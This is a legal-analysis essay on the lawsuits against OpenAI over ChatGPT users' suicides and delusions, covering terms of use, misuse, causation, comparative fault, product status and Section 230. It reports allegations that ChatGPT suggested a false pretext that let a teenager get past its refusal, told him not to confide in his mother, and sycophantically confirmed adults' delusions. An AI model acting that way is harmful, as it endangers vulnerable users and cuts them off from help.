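OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. As Insurance Journal (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* report it, the company made four main points:

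- Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it.
- ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.
- His full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and he wrote there that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help.

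OpenAI argued that if anything can count as a cause of Adam's death, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism. The company also blamed his failure to heed warnings and other people's failure to respond to his distress, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, carried by 1001rss. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act.

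Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists the formal defences as lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230. If ChatGPT did not cause the death, OpenAI owes nothing, and unforeseeable misuse might also defeat the claim. Comparative fault only reduces the damages by the share of fault the jury assigns to the user.

### Whether the terms of use bind anyone

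OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm (Newser, *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*). The company also cites a clause limiting its liability, under which users agree not to rely on the output "as a sole source of truth or factual information" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*).

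California's Family Code allows minors to cancel, or "disaffirm", most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies within that period, the heirs or personal representative may do so instead. The Raines could therefore probably cancel OpenAI's terms on their son's behalf.

OpenAI might reply that nobody can keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its burdens. A federal judge in Illinois accepted a version of that argument in *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012). But the teenagers in that case were still using Facebook while they tried to avoid its terms, whereas Adam's parents are not benefiting from his account.

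The wrongful-death claim belongs to the parents themselves, and their son's use of ChatGPT did not by itself make them parties to the terms. But in *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a California appeal court held that a release defeated a wrongful-death claim by survivors who had not signed it. The young man who died had signed it before a scuba class, giving up the duty of care on which their claim depended. The family of an adult ChatGPT user could face the same argument if the terms contained a clear enough release.

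Even when an adult agrees to a release, California courts do not enforce it against a claim of gross negligence, and a manufacturer cannot use its contract with a consumer to avoid strict liability for a defective product. The clause OpenAI cites also seems irrelevant, because it concerns accuracy and the Raines' main complaint is not that ChatGPT gave their son false information.

OpenAI's terms of use may matter more as evidence of how Adam behaved than as a contract. Even then, the parental consent rule is awkward for OpenAI. The Raines allege that the company did not verify ages, that its system had recorded their son's age, and that he paid for a monthly subscription from at least January 2025. If they are right, OpenAI would struggle to argue that a 16-year-old's use of ChatGPT was unforeseeable.

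### Getting round a safeguard

California's standard jury instruction on misuse requires the defendant to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Car makers, for example, have to plan for collisions because they are foreseeable, even though people don't buy cars to crash them. OpenAI's terms forbid questions about self-harm and attempts to get round the guardrails, which suggests that the company expected some users to try both.

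The complaint includes an exchange in which ChatGPT at first resisted a question and Adam then gave a false, harmless reason for asking it. According to the Raines, ChatGPT had suggested that reason shortly before, in a reply that also allowed that he might be asking for himself. A jury that believed this would find it hard to treat his evasion as extraordinary.

A jury might well excuse the company if a stranger opened a new account, asked one question and gave a plausible false reason for it, because the model would have no other information about the user. But Adam had been writing about suicide for months to a system that stored what he told it. The Raines allege that OpenAI had nevertheless instructed the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. A safeguard that takes the latest message at face value after such a history looks more like a design problem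 than a misuse problem.

OpenAI's better argument is that no safeguard can stop every user who lies, and that a model that refused every question related to suicide would also refuse to help novelists, nurses and worried friends. That argument belongs under the risk-benefit test, where the jury weighs how a stricter design would harm other users. It doesn't show that Adam's conduct was unforeseeable.

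### More than 100 referrals

The referrals are perhaps the most useful fact in OpenAI's answer, because they suggest that its safeguards worked at least some of the time. They are relevant to whether the company took reasonable care and whether Adam ignored good advice. The Raines accept that ChatGPT sometimes suggested seeking help, but allege that it did so perfunctorily and then continued the same conversation, and that the referrals therefore gave a false impression of safety.

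The total number of referrals cannot settle this dispute, because a referral followed by a refusal is very different from one followed by the information the user wanted. The jury would have to read what followed each referral. The two sides' figures also don't show how many of the 377 flagged messages received a referral.

A warning does not usually excuse a dangerous design. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the successor to the summary that Florida's courts relied on in Garcia's case, treats warnings as no substitute for a reasonably safe design. For example, a saw with a warning label may still need a blade guard. The number of referrals could even hurt OpenAI, because a careful company might have concluded long before the hundredth that they were not working and tried something else, such as alerting a parent.

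### Earlier illness and the cause of death

Both sides rely on evidence that Adam's suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT, but they disagree about what it implies. The complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had had such thoughts since he was about 11.

In California, a cause must be a substantial factor in the harm, which means it must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. Conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so OpenAI would win on this point if the jury concluded that Adam would have died anyway. His history makes that possible but does not make it likely. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, and by his own account he had lived with them for about five years before his last seven months with ChatGPT. The Raines would ask what changed in those months. OpenAI could answer that much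 else changes in a 16-year-old's life, and that his heavier use may have been a symptom of his worsening state rather than its cause.

The family faces a real difficulty in proving causation, because a person who is getting worse may well use a chatbot more. They allege that Adam's use "skyrocketed" after the February 2025 rule change, but the number of flagged messages had been rising since December. The content of ChatGPT's replies is better evidence of causation than the hours he spent using it. If a reply persuaded Adam not to confide in his mother, the jury could consider what she would have done had he told her.

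Illness alone does not excuse a careless defendant. Under a long-standing rule, a wrongdoer is liable for the harm he causes even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable. A driver who carelessly hits someone with brittle bones must pay for the fractures, even if a healthier person would only have been bruised. The jury may consider what would have happened to the person without the accident, and it should not hold the defendant liable for harm that an earlier condition would have caused on its own.

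OpenAI could also have planned for vulnerable users. The complaint quotes an estimate by Altman that about 1,500 people a week who had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT still died. This rough guess doesn't imply that ChatGPT contributed to any of those deaths, but it does suggest that Altman regarded suicidal people as a regular part of ChatGPT's user base. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have users with all kinds of illnesses, so a design that is safe only for healthy users is hard to defend.

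OpenAI's first point is stronger under the older suicide rule. The exception for negligence in *Tate* applies only if the defendant caused the mental illness. If Adam was ill before he used ChatGPT, ChatGPT did not cause his illness, though his parents could argue that it made the illness much worse. They would do better to rely on foreseeability, as the Washington families did in *Scott*. The 377 flags would help them more on that issue than any argument about the origin of his illness.

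OpenAI's fourth point, about the full chat history, is the hardest to assess from outside. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI also said it had given the transcripts to the court under seal, and added in a December 2025 update that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would decide. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company has also argued that Adam found information elsewhere. If he did, that would weaken the Raines' claim that ChatGPT supplied the information, but not their claim that it encouraged him and cut him off from help.

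### What the parents could have done

In *Gibson v. Gibson* (1971), the California Supreme Court abolished parents' immunity from their children's negligence suits and required parents to act as a reasonably prudent parent would in similar circumstances. A parent who sues over a child's death can therefore lose part of the award if the parent's own carelessness contributed to the death.

To use this rule, OpenAI would have to show what the Raines knew or should have known. OpenAI cites Adam's messages about ignored cries for help. The complaint includes a similar message, in which he wrote that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had said nothing. But that message is his account of what she failed to see, and it does not establish that a reasonable parent would have understood what the injury meant. Three days later, the Raines allege, ChatGPT told him it was wise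 for now not to open up to her.

A jury might think that the parents could have seen some signs of their son's distress at home. They say that they could not see his conversations and learned of ChatGPT's part only when they searched his devices after his death. OpenAI announced parental controls after they sued. If the Raines' account is right, the company had months of explicit messages while the parents had, at most, ambiguous signs. It would be odd to assign the parents a large share of the fault on those facts, though a small share is conceivable.

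### Dividing the damages

Adam can be at fault only for what he did, such as disguising a question or ignoring advice to seek help. His earlier suicidal thoughts cannot count as fault, because an illness is not careless conduct. In judging his actions, the jury would compare him with a reasonably careful person of his age, intelligence and experience, not with an adult.

Whether suicide should count as fault at all is a harder question. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let a hospital blame a patient for harming herself, because its staff had a duty to prevent that harm. The reasoning is persuasive, because it makes little sense to reduce damages on account of self-harm when the company had a duty to guard against it. But a hospital takes charge of its patients, and OpenAI would say that it did not take charge of its users. A court that accepts only a general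 duty of care may well let the jury decide the user's share of the fault.

California adopted comparative fault in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975) and extended it to strict product liability three years later, in a case about a driver who was not wearing his shoulder harness when he was thrown from his car. The rule also applies when relatives sue for wrongful death.

Take an invented example. A jury values the family's loss at $10 million and assigns 30% of the fault to the user and 70% to the company. The damages fall by $3 million, and the company pays $7 million. If the jury had assigned 60% to the user, the company would still pay $4 million. Other states would treat the same findings differently:

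| Rule | User 30% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Damages fall by the user's share (California) | $7 million | $4 million |
| No recovery if the user is more than half at fault (Florida, since 2023, for most negligence and product claims) | $7 million | Nothing |
| No recovery if the user is at fault at all (the older rule) | Nothing | Nothing |

Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still apply the older rule, contributory negligence, in ordinary negligence cases. A jury there that found the user 1% at fault would have to award nothing, even if it found the company 99% at fault. A single question whose purpose the user disguised could therefore defeat the whole claim, whereas a California jury would weigh it with the other evidence when assigning each side a percentage of fault.

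If the parents were also at fault, their own award would be reduced further. If the jury in the example assigned 30% of the fault to the user, 10% to the parents and 60% to the company, the parents would recover $6 million.

### Where the case stands

No jury appears to have considered any of these defences yet. California's courts have coordinated *Raine* with other suits over ChatGPT, as OpenAI described in its *Update on mental health-related work*. The group included 33 suits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. No trial date for *Raine* seems to have been announced by early December 2026.

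## The coordinated ChatGPT cases in California: product or service, and duties to adults

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. On November 6, lawyers from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four concerned deaths by suicide, including Zane Shamblin's. The plaintiffs in the other three had survived what their lawyers call AI-related delusional disorder. Only one of the seven users, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, was a minor. Age checks and parental controls would not have protected the other six, so their lawyers need a theory of what a chatbot company owes adults.

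### How the suits came before one judge

California lets one judge take over suits filed in different counties if they share important questions of fact or law. The lawyers behind the seven new suits asked for coordination in November 2025 and proposed to include *Raine*. Four more suits were on the list by the January hearing. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The 12 suits became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. He left out a thirteenth because he had received no confirmation of proper notice.

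OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her, opposed it. Murphy put every case on hold until a trial judge took over, and until then nobody could file new challenges to the complaints. The delay was probably worst for the Raines, since their case was the oldest.

The trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the claimants in August 2026, with four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft was also a defendant by then. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expected to join the proceeding. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, and the other two are from people who say ChatGPT caused a psychosis from which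 they are recovering. The San Francisco Focal put the total at 33 on December 1. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on a demurrer, chosen test cases for early trial or set a trial date.

Coordination mainly saves work on questions about the company. The lawyers who requested it estimated that the first eight cases alone would need sworn testimony from at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. An engineer who worked on GPT-4o, the model involved in all eight cases, can now testify once. Judge Schulman can decide once whether ChatGPT is a product, and a single appeal court will review his ruling.

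The same lawyers argued that the cases had no other "appreciable differences", since the model and the defendants were the same. That is convincing about the model but much less so about the users. Mathias Habib had no history of mental illness, according to his lawyers, while *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a San Francisco claimant with bipolar disorder. Each user had a different chat history and different troubles outside the chat, so causation, comparative fault and damages must be decided separately for each case. Each claimant also keeps their own claim and may have their own trial, unlike the members of a class action. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help all the claimants, but it would not establish that ChatGPT harmed any particular user.

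### What depends on the word "product"

OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The families reply that ChatGPT's design choices are product defects. If OpenAI is right, the families cannot claim strict liability, so they also lose the consumer-expectations test and the burden of proof that *Barker* puts on the manufacturer.

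Whether ChatGPT is a product could matter more for adults than for minors, who can usually cancel OpenAI's terms. A clear release in those terms could defeat an adult's claim of ordinary negligence but not one of strict liability. If ChatGPT is not a product, some adults could therefore have to prove at least gross negligence.

Losing the argument that ChatGPT is a product would not end the case for most families. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handles a similar group of suits against social media companies in Los Angeles, dismissed the product-liability claims in October 2023, as the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts. But her original decision, the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Defendants' Demurrer to Master Complaint and Three Short Form Complaints* (2023), let the claimants proceed in negligence, though Schulman need not follow her.

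### The whole service or each feature

Courts have used two methods to decide whether social media is a product. One is to look at the platform as a whole, as a California trial judge did in *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023). The judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" because it connects its users, and dismissed a claim of negligent design. The ChatGPT families also plead negligent design, and after *Jacobs* they cannot assume that a negligence claim avoids the product question.

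Later that year, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, asked whether each function the claimants challenged was a product, and refused to classify whole platforms. The answer depended on whether the function resembled a tangible object or was closer to ideas and expression. Her *Order granting and denying in part* allowed some product claims and dismissed others. Judge Conway drew a similar line between design and content in *Garcia*.

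If Schulman considers ChatGPT as a whole, OpenAI has a reasonable argument that it is a service. People use ChatGPT over the internet, many pay for it monthly, and the company keeps changing it after they sign up. But the reason given in *Jacobs* does not apply, because ChatGPT mostly generates replies itself and does not connect its users with one another. Customers are also not paying for a professional's skill, as they would be with a lawyer or a hairdresser. OpenAI supplies the same software to everyone who uses a given version.

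The whole-platform method also gives too much weight to how a company delivers its software. Under this method, a firm that sold a word processor on a disc could turn it into a service by moving it online and charging a subscription, even though the program would work exactly as before. The method also gives one answer for every feature of ChatGPT, however differently they work. Three features that the families complain about show how much these differences matter.

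The families allege that GPT-4o's memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" and fostered dependency. Under the federal method, memory is probably a product, because it works the same way whatever the user discusses and an engineer could switch it off without judging any idea in the chat. A claimant would still have to show that the stored details changed the replies in a way that contributed to the harm, which could be hard if the user had repeated those details in every conversation.

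Crisis-detection software has to process what the user writes, but a complaint that it missed signs of danger, or that nothing happened when it found them, is not a complaint about an idea. It could still concern either a product or a service. A home smoke alarm is a product, while a company that monitors the alarm and calls the fire brigade provides a service. Similarly, if a family complains that OpenAI's software failed to act on its own risk scores, the claim looks like one about a product. If they complain that OpenAI's staff should have read the conversation and called someone, it looks like a claim about a service, and they would do better to plead ordinary negligence.

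Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with and praise its users whatever they write. This feature matters most in the cases of adults who say that ChatGPT confirmed their delusions. It is also the hardest feature to classify, because it exists only in the words of the replies.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell gravely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeal court refused to treat the guide's contents as a product. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. OpenAI would compare a sycophantic reply to the mushroom guide, since both give bad advice in words. The families would compare the model to a faulty compass, since it tends to agree with whatever the user already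 believes. The compass comparison seems better for a tendency that appears across thousands of unrelated conversations, but it is weaker for a single reply that endorses one false belief.

An article in National Law Review raises a different doubt, suggesting that the usual analysis of design defects may not fit a reply that nobody programmed. It quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that developers do not know "at a specific or precise level" why a model produces the words it does. I think this is less of an obstacle than it sounds.

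Trials can show that a lower dose of a drug is safer even if the drug company does not know exactly why the drug works. Similarly, a developer can run two versions of a model through the same conversations and count how often each one endorses a delusion. The model's opacity is a bigger problem for causation, because it is hard to prove that a less flattering version would have replied differently in one particular conversation.

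A mixed ruling is therefore quite possible. A court could treat ChatGPT's memory and crisis detection as products but leave it unclear whether its flattering agreement with users is one. That would help the families of people who sent ChatGPT explicit messages about suicide more than it would help the adults who complain mainly of delusions.

### What a company owes an adult

California law requires people and companies to act with reasonable care, but it does not generally require them to rescue a stranger. This favours claims about what ChatGPT did over claims about what OpenAI failed to do, though the two can be hard to separate. A driver who doesn't brake for a pedestrian has done more than fail to rescue them, because braking is part of driving carefully. The families can similarly argue that recognising a crisis is part of running a chatbot carefully.

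OpenAI's best precedent is probably *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, aged 24, died by suicide after pastors at his church counselled him. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty, even if they can foresee the danger. It also worried that a duty would discourage people from seeking help. OpenAI can argue that if a pastor who knows a troubled man personally has no duty to refer him to a doctor, a software company has none either.

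The comparison has limits. The judges in *Nally* were protecting free and religious counselling, while OpenAI runs a business. OpenAI also has more control over ChatGPT than a church has over its pastors, because it designed the product, tested it on millions of people and can correct it for every user overnight. *Nally* concerns a duty to prevent a suicide that has other causes, so it offers less protection to a company whose product allegedly made the person's condition worse.

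An adult may have good reasons to discuss death with a chatbot, such as a terminal illness, a bereavement or a novel, and may resent being treated like a child. A design that is too permissive for a 14-year-old could be reasonable for most adults. But reasonable care also depends on what the company knows about the person. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, one claimant says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them. If that is true, the company could have learned much more about the risk from his messages than from his age.

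### Interrupting a conversation and alerting someone

A company that detects a crisis could change its replies or stop the conversation, or it could alert somebody outside it. The legal case for the first kind of response is much stronger. When OpenAI stops ChatGPT from continuing a dangerous role-play, it is only controlling its own software, and it discloses nothing to anyone. A court could require this as ordinary care without creating any duty to rescue. (Whether ending the conversation is actually safer than continuing it more carefully is the empirical question that the risk-benefit test leaves to the jury.)

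Alerting someone else is closer to a rescue, and even psychiatrists don't always have to do it. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents that she might take her own life, because confidentiality mattered more when the danger was only to the patient. The psychiatrist still had to treat her with reasonable care. It would be strange for a court to require more disclosure from a chatbot company than from a doctor, at least when the user is an adult who hasn't agreed to it. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature avoids most of this difficulty by letting users nominate a contact in advance.

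The law is different when the danger is to someone else. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. No court seems to have applied this duty to a chatbot company, but several claimants are now asking for a similar one.

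Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have filed seven federal suits in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and should have told the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reported. OpenAI has said that it banned the account but did not see a threat imminent enough to report to the police. In a Florida suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the company denies that it could have known the shooter's plans or had to warn people about them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the families' allegations are true, the Tumbler Ridge claim is stronger on what OpenAI knew, because the company had already flagged the account. The families would still need to establish that OpenAI had a duty to report the shooter,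 since it was not the shooter's therapist.

A court can also order an intervention before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe said her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked a San Francisco judge to make OpenAI block his account and ensure that he had not opened new ones. OpenAI said it suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, but Doe's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused it of refusing to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Because Doe had come forward with a specific fear, the judge did not have to decide whether OpenAI should search everyone's conversations for threats.

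Searching everyone's conversations considerably reduces their privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. OpenAI could thus be sued for reading too much as well as too little. It could reduce this conflict by having software check chats first and telling users plainly when a person may read them.

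False alarms are the other drawback, and they are hard to avoid when few users are in real danger. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 of a million users are in danger, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 people who are in danger and 9,990 who are not, so about 11 in every 12 alerts are mistaken. Showing those 9,990 people a helpline number does little harm, but sending the police to their homes could do a great deal. Adults who had heard of such visits might also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, or to anyone. Human review would remove some of the mistakes, but strangers would have to read thousands of the most private conversations on the service.

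These drawbacks make a general duty to alert outsiders about adult users hard to defend, but they do little to excuse a company whose chatbot keeps encouraging a person after the company's own software has flagged that person's messages.

### Claims that borrow another law

Some claimants rely on statutes that were not written for chatbots. In California, a defendant who breaks a safety law is presumed negligent if the breach caused the harm, the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the injured person belongs to the group it protects. This doctrine is called negligence per se, and Garcia used it in Florida.

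All four of the November 2025 suits over deaths cite California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, and Shamblin's parents also cite manslaughter. The requirement that the act be deliberate is a serious obstacle. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a suit over an Ozzy Osbourne song, a California appeal court held that the crime requires active and intentional participation in the events leading to the suicide. ChatGPT's replies, unlike a record, were at least addressed to one person. But the intention would have to be OpenAI's, and a company that carelessly releases an unsafe model does not intend anyone's death. Involuntary manslaughter requires only carelessness well beyond ordinary negligence, but a family who could prove that would have little need for the presumption of negligence that breaking a criminal law can create.

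Other claimants say ChatGPT practised a profession without a licence. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, allege that it acted as an unlicensed medical adviser, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that another couple say it effectively practised medicine when it drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication.

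The licensing argument fits the epilepsy claim better, because planning a particular patient's medication is the sort of work that licensing laws reserve for doctors, unlike general conversation about sadness. But the missing licence did not itself injure anyone. The parents would still have to show that a competent doctor would have given different advice, which would prove most of an ordinary negligence case. The licensing argument might instead help them persuade a court to hold ChatGPT to the standard of a professional rather than that of a well-meaning friend.

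The claim that ChatGPT practised psychology is also hard to reconcile with the argument that it is a product. Doctors and psychologists provide services, so a claimant who makes this claim comes close to agreeing with OpenAI that ChatGPT is a service. Claimants may plead inconsistent theories at the start of a case. A jury might find it odd to hear that ChatGPT was both a defective product and an unqualified therapist, although the second description would strengthen the comparison with *Tarasoff*.

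Licensing laws can also support a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. A private claimant can get money back and an order to stop the practice, but not damages, so the claim is more useful for changing ChatGPT than for compensating a family.

### Lyons: one event in two courts

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then died by suicide. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o. Both estates allege that the chatbot reinforced his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate, represented by First County Bank, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court that December. That suit is now part of the coordinated proceeding. Later in December, Emily Lyons,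 who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco.

Both estates allege a defective design, a failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition, and Lyons also accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss her case or pause it until the state court had finished. It argued that two cases would waste the courts' resources and produce piecemeal litigation, according to *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

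OpenAI relied on a 1976 Supreme Court decision, *Colorado River*, which lets a federal court step aside for a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. On April 13, Seeborg refused to step aside. A federal court should not give up a case within its jurisdiction merely because a state court is hearing a similar one, and he saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in Lyons's case. He also wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law by suggesting that he had to defer.

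His reasons for that doubt matter beyond this case. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide. Liability for failure to warn depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known, and the company could have known of one risk without knowing of the other.

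If OpenAI's records showed many messages flagged for self-harm and none flagged for violence, they would help Lyons prove that the company should have foreseen Soelberg's suicide, but would do little to help his mother's estate. Messages in which a user calls a relative an assassin would be better evidence of the danger to that relative. One jury could find that OpenAI should have warned about suicide, and another that it had no reason to foresee a killing, without contradicting each other.

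The estates also face different defences. OpenAI can ask a jury to reduce Soelberg's damages for his own conduct, and may try to rely on the terms he accepted. It cannot blame his mother for how he used ChatGPT, and his agreement to the terms did not bind her. But her estate must show that her son's violence did not break the chain of causation and that OpenAI owed a duty to people who never used ChatGPT.

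Both courts will apply state law to most of these questions, and neither trial judge has to follow the other. Seeborg could decide ChatGPT is a product while Schulman decides it is a service. The two estates would then face different rules for the same model and the same months of conversation until a higher court resolved the disagreement.

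## Section 230: does the internet immunity law cover text a chatbot writes?

OpenAI has pleaded Section 230 as a defence, which could defeat many of the families' claims in either court, whatever the judges decide about products and duties. The law protects online services from liability for what other people post. Congress passed it in 1996, after a New York judge had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy screened messages for offensive material. That ruling gave services a reason not to screen messages at all. The law firm Gupta Wessler (2026) argues in an appeal brief that Congress wanted to encourage internet companies to remove offensive content. Section 230 let a company delete some posts without becoming liable for the rest.

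Congress was thinking of services that carry other people's words. A chatbot mostly generates its own, and the statute says nothing specific about that.

### The text and the three questions

Subsection (c)(1) provides that no provider or user of an "interactive computer service", roughly an online service, "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". The 2017 edition of the U.S. Code defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of online information. Another clause, which the law firm Manatt quotes in *Communications Decency Act Does Not Bar Claims Against Social Media Companies*, rules out liability under any state law inconsistent with Section 230. The families' negligence and product claims all arise under state law.

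Courts turn this text into three questions:

- Does the defendant provide an online service?
- Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the harmful content?
- Did someone else provide that content?

The defence succeeds only if the answer to every question is yes. Defendants often organise their briefs around these questions, as Snap, the maker of Snapchat, did when it asked a court to dismiss a suit by New Mexico's attorney general.

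ChatGPT and Character.AI almost certainly count as online services under Section 230. The statute's definition includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and the companies behind them offer the public such software over the internet. The disputes are over whether a claim treats the company as a publisher and who provided the words, and the answers can differ between two claims in the same suit.

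### A sentence the model composes

If a chatbot tells a despairing user that nobody in his family cares about him, a claim based on that sentence treats the company as its publisher or speaker. Immunity then depends on whether someone else provided the sentence. No other person wrote it, so the company would have to attribute it to the people who wrote the model's training text or to the user whose messages prompted it.

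The argument from training text is that a language model only recombines what other people have written. Its supporters can point out that the statute covers software that digests and reorganises content, which fairly describes part of what a chatbot does. The argument from the prompt is that a chatbot writes only when a user asks it to, and that the user steers what follows. Reason associates this view with the lawyer Jess Miers and with Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticised the ruling in *Garcia*.

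Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, does not think the law protects the company behind a chatbot, Reason reports. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he said that a program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content. The attorney Eric Holmes explains in *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, that the law does not protect services from responsibility for information they have developed themselves.

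Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* disputes the "remix" argument. Its author has an interest in the question because his firm represents the activist Robby Starbuck in a defamation suit against Google. He argues that the training text cannot have provided a falsehood that existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it. He also borrows law professor Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before. If rearranging words were enough to make them somebody else's, newspaper columnists would not count as the creators of their own columns.

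The opponents of immunity have the stronger argument, mainly because of the words "in part". A user may well be partly responsible for a chatbot's reply, but that doesn't protect the company if it is partly responsible too. The reference to software that digests content doesn't make the company immune either, because it only helps to show that the company runs a covered service, and a covered service can still create its own content.

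Nearly every website affects its users' posts somehow, so courts do not apply "in part" quite literally. A service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading decision is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a site that matched people looking for somewhere to live. Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, refused immunity for profiles built from discriminatory questions that the site made users answer. But the site kept its immunity for an open-ended "Additional Comments" box, which gave users no hint of what to write.

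For the despairing user, that means asking who supplied the harmful part of the reply. Unless he asked for those exact words, he supplied only the subject, and the model supplied the statement that nobody cares about him. A company would have a stronger claim to immunity if a user dictated a false accusation against a neighbour and asked the chatbot only to correct the spelling.

### What a judge decided about AI-written advertisements

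The closest ruling so far comes from a suit over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The victims, who lost money on a Chinese penny stock, alleged that the scammers used Meta's advertising tools. One of these tools, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write text and make images. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes a test in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement offering 10% weekly returns. The tool produced versions with that offer and added lines the journalist had not written, including one about escaping life from paycheck to paycheck with "our proven system".

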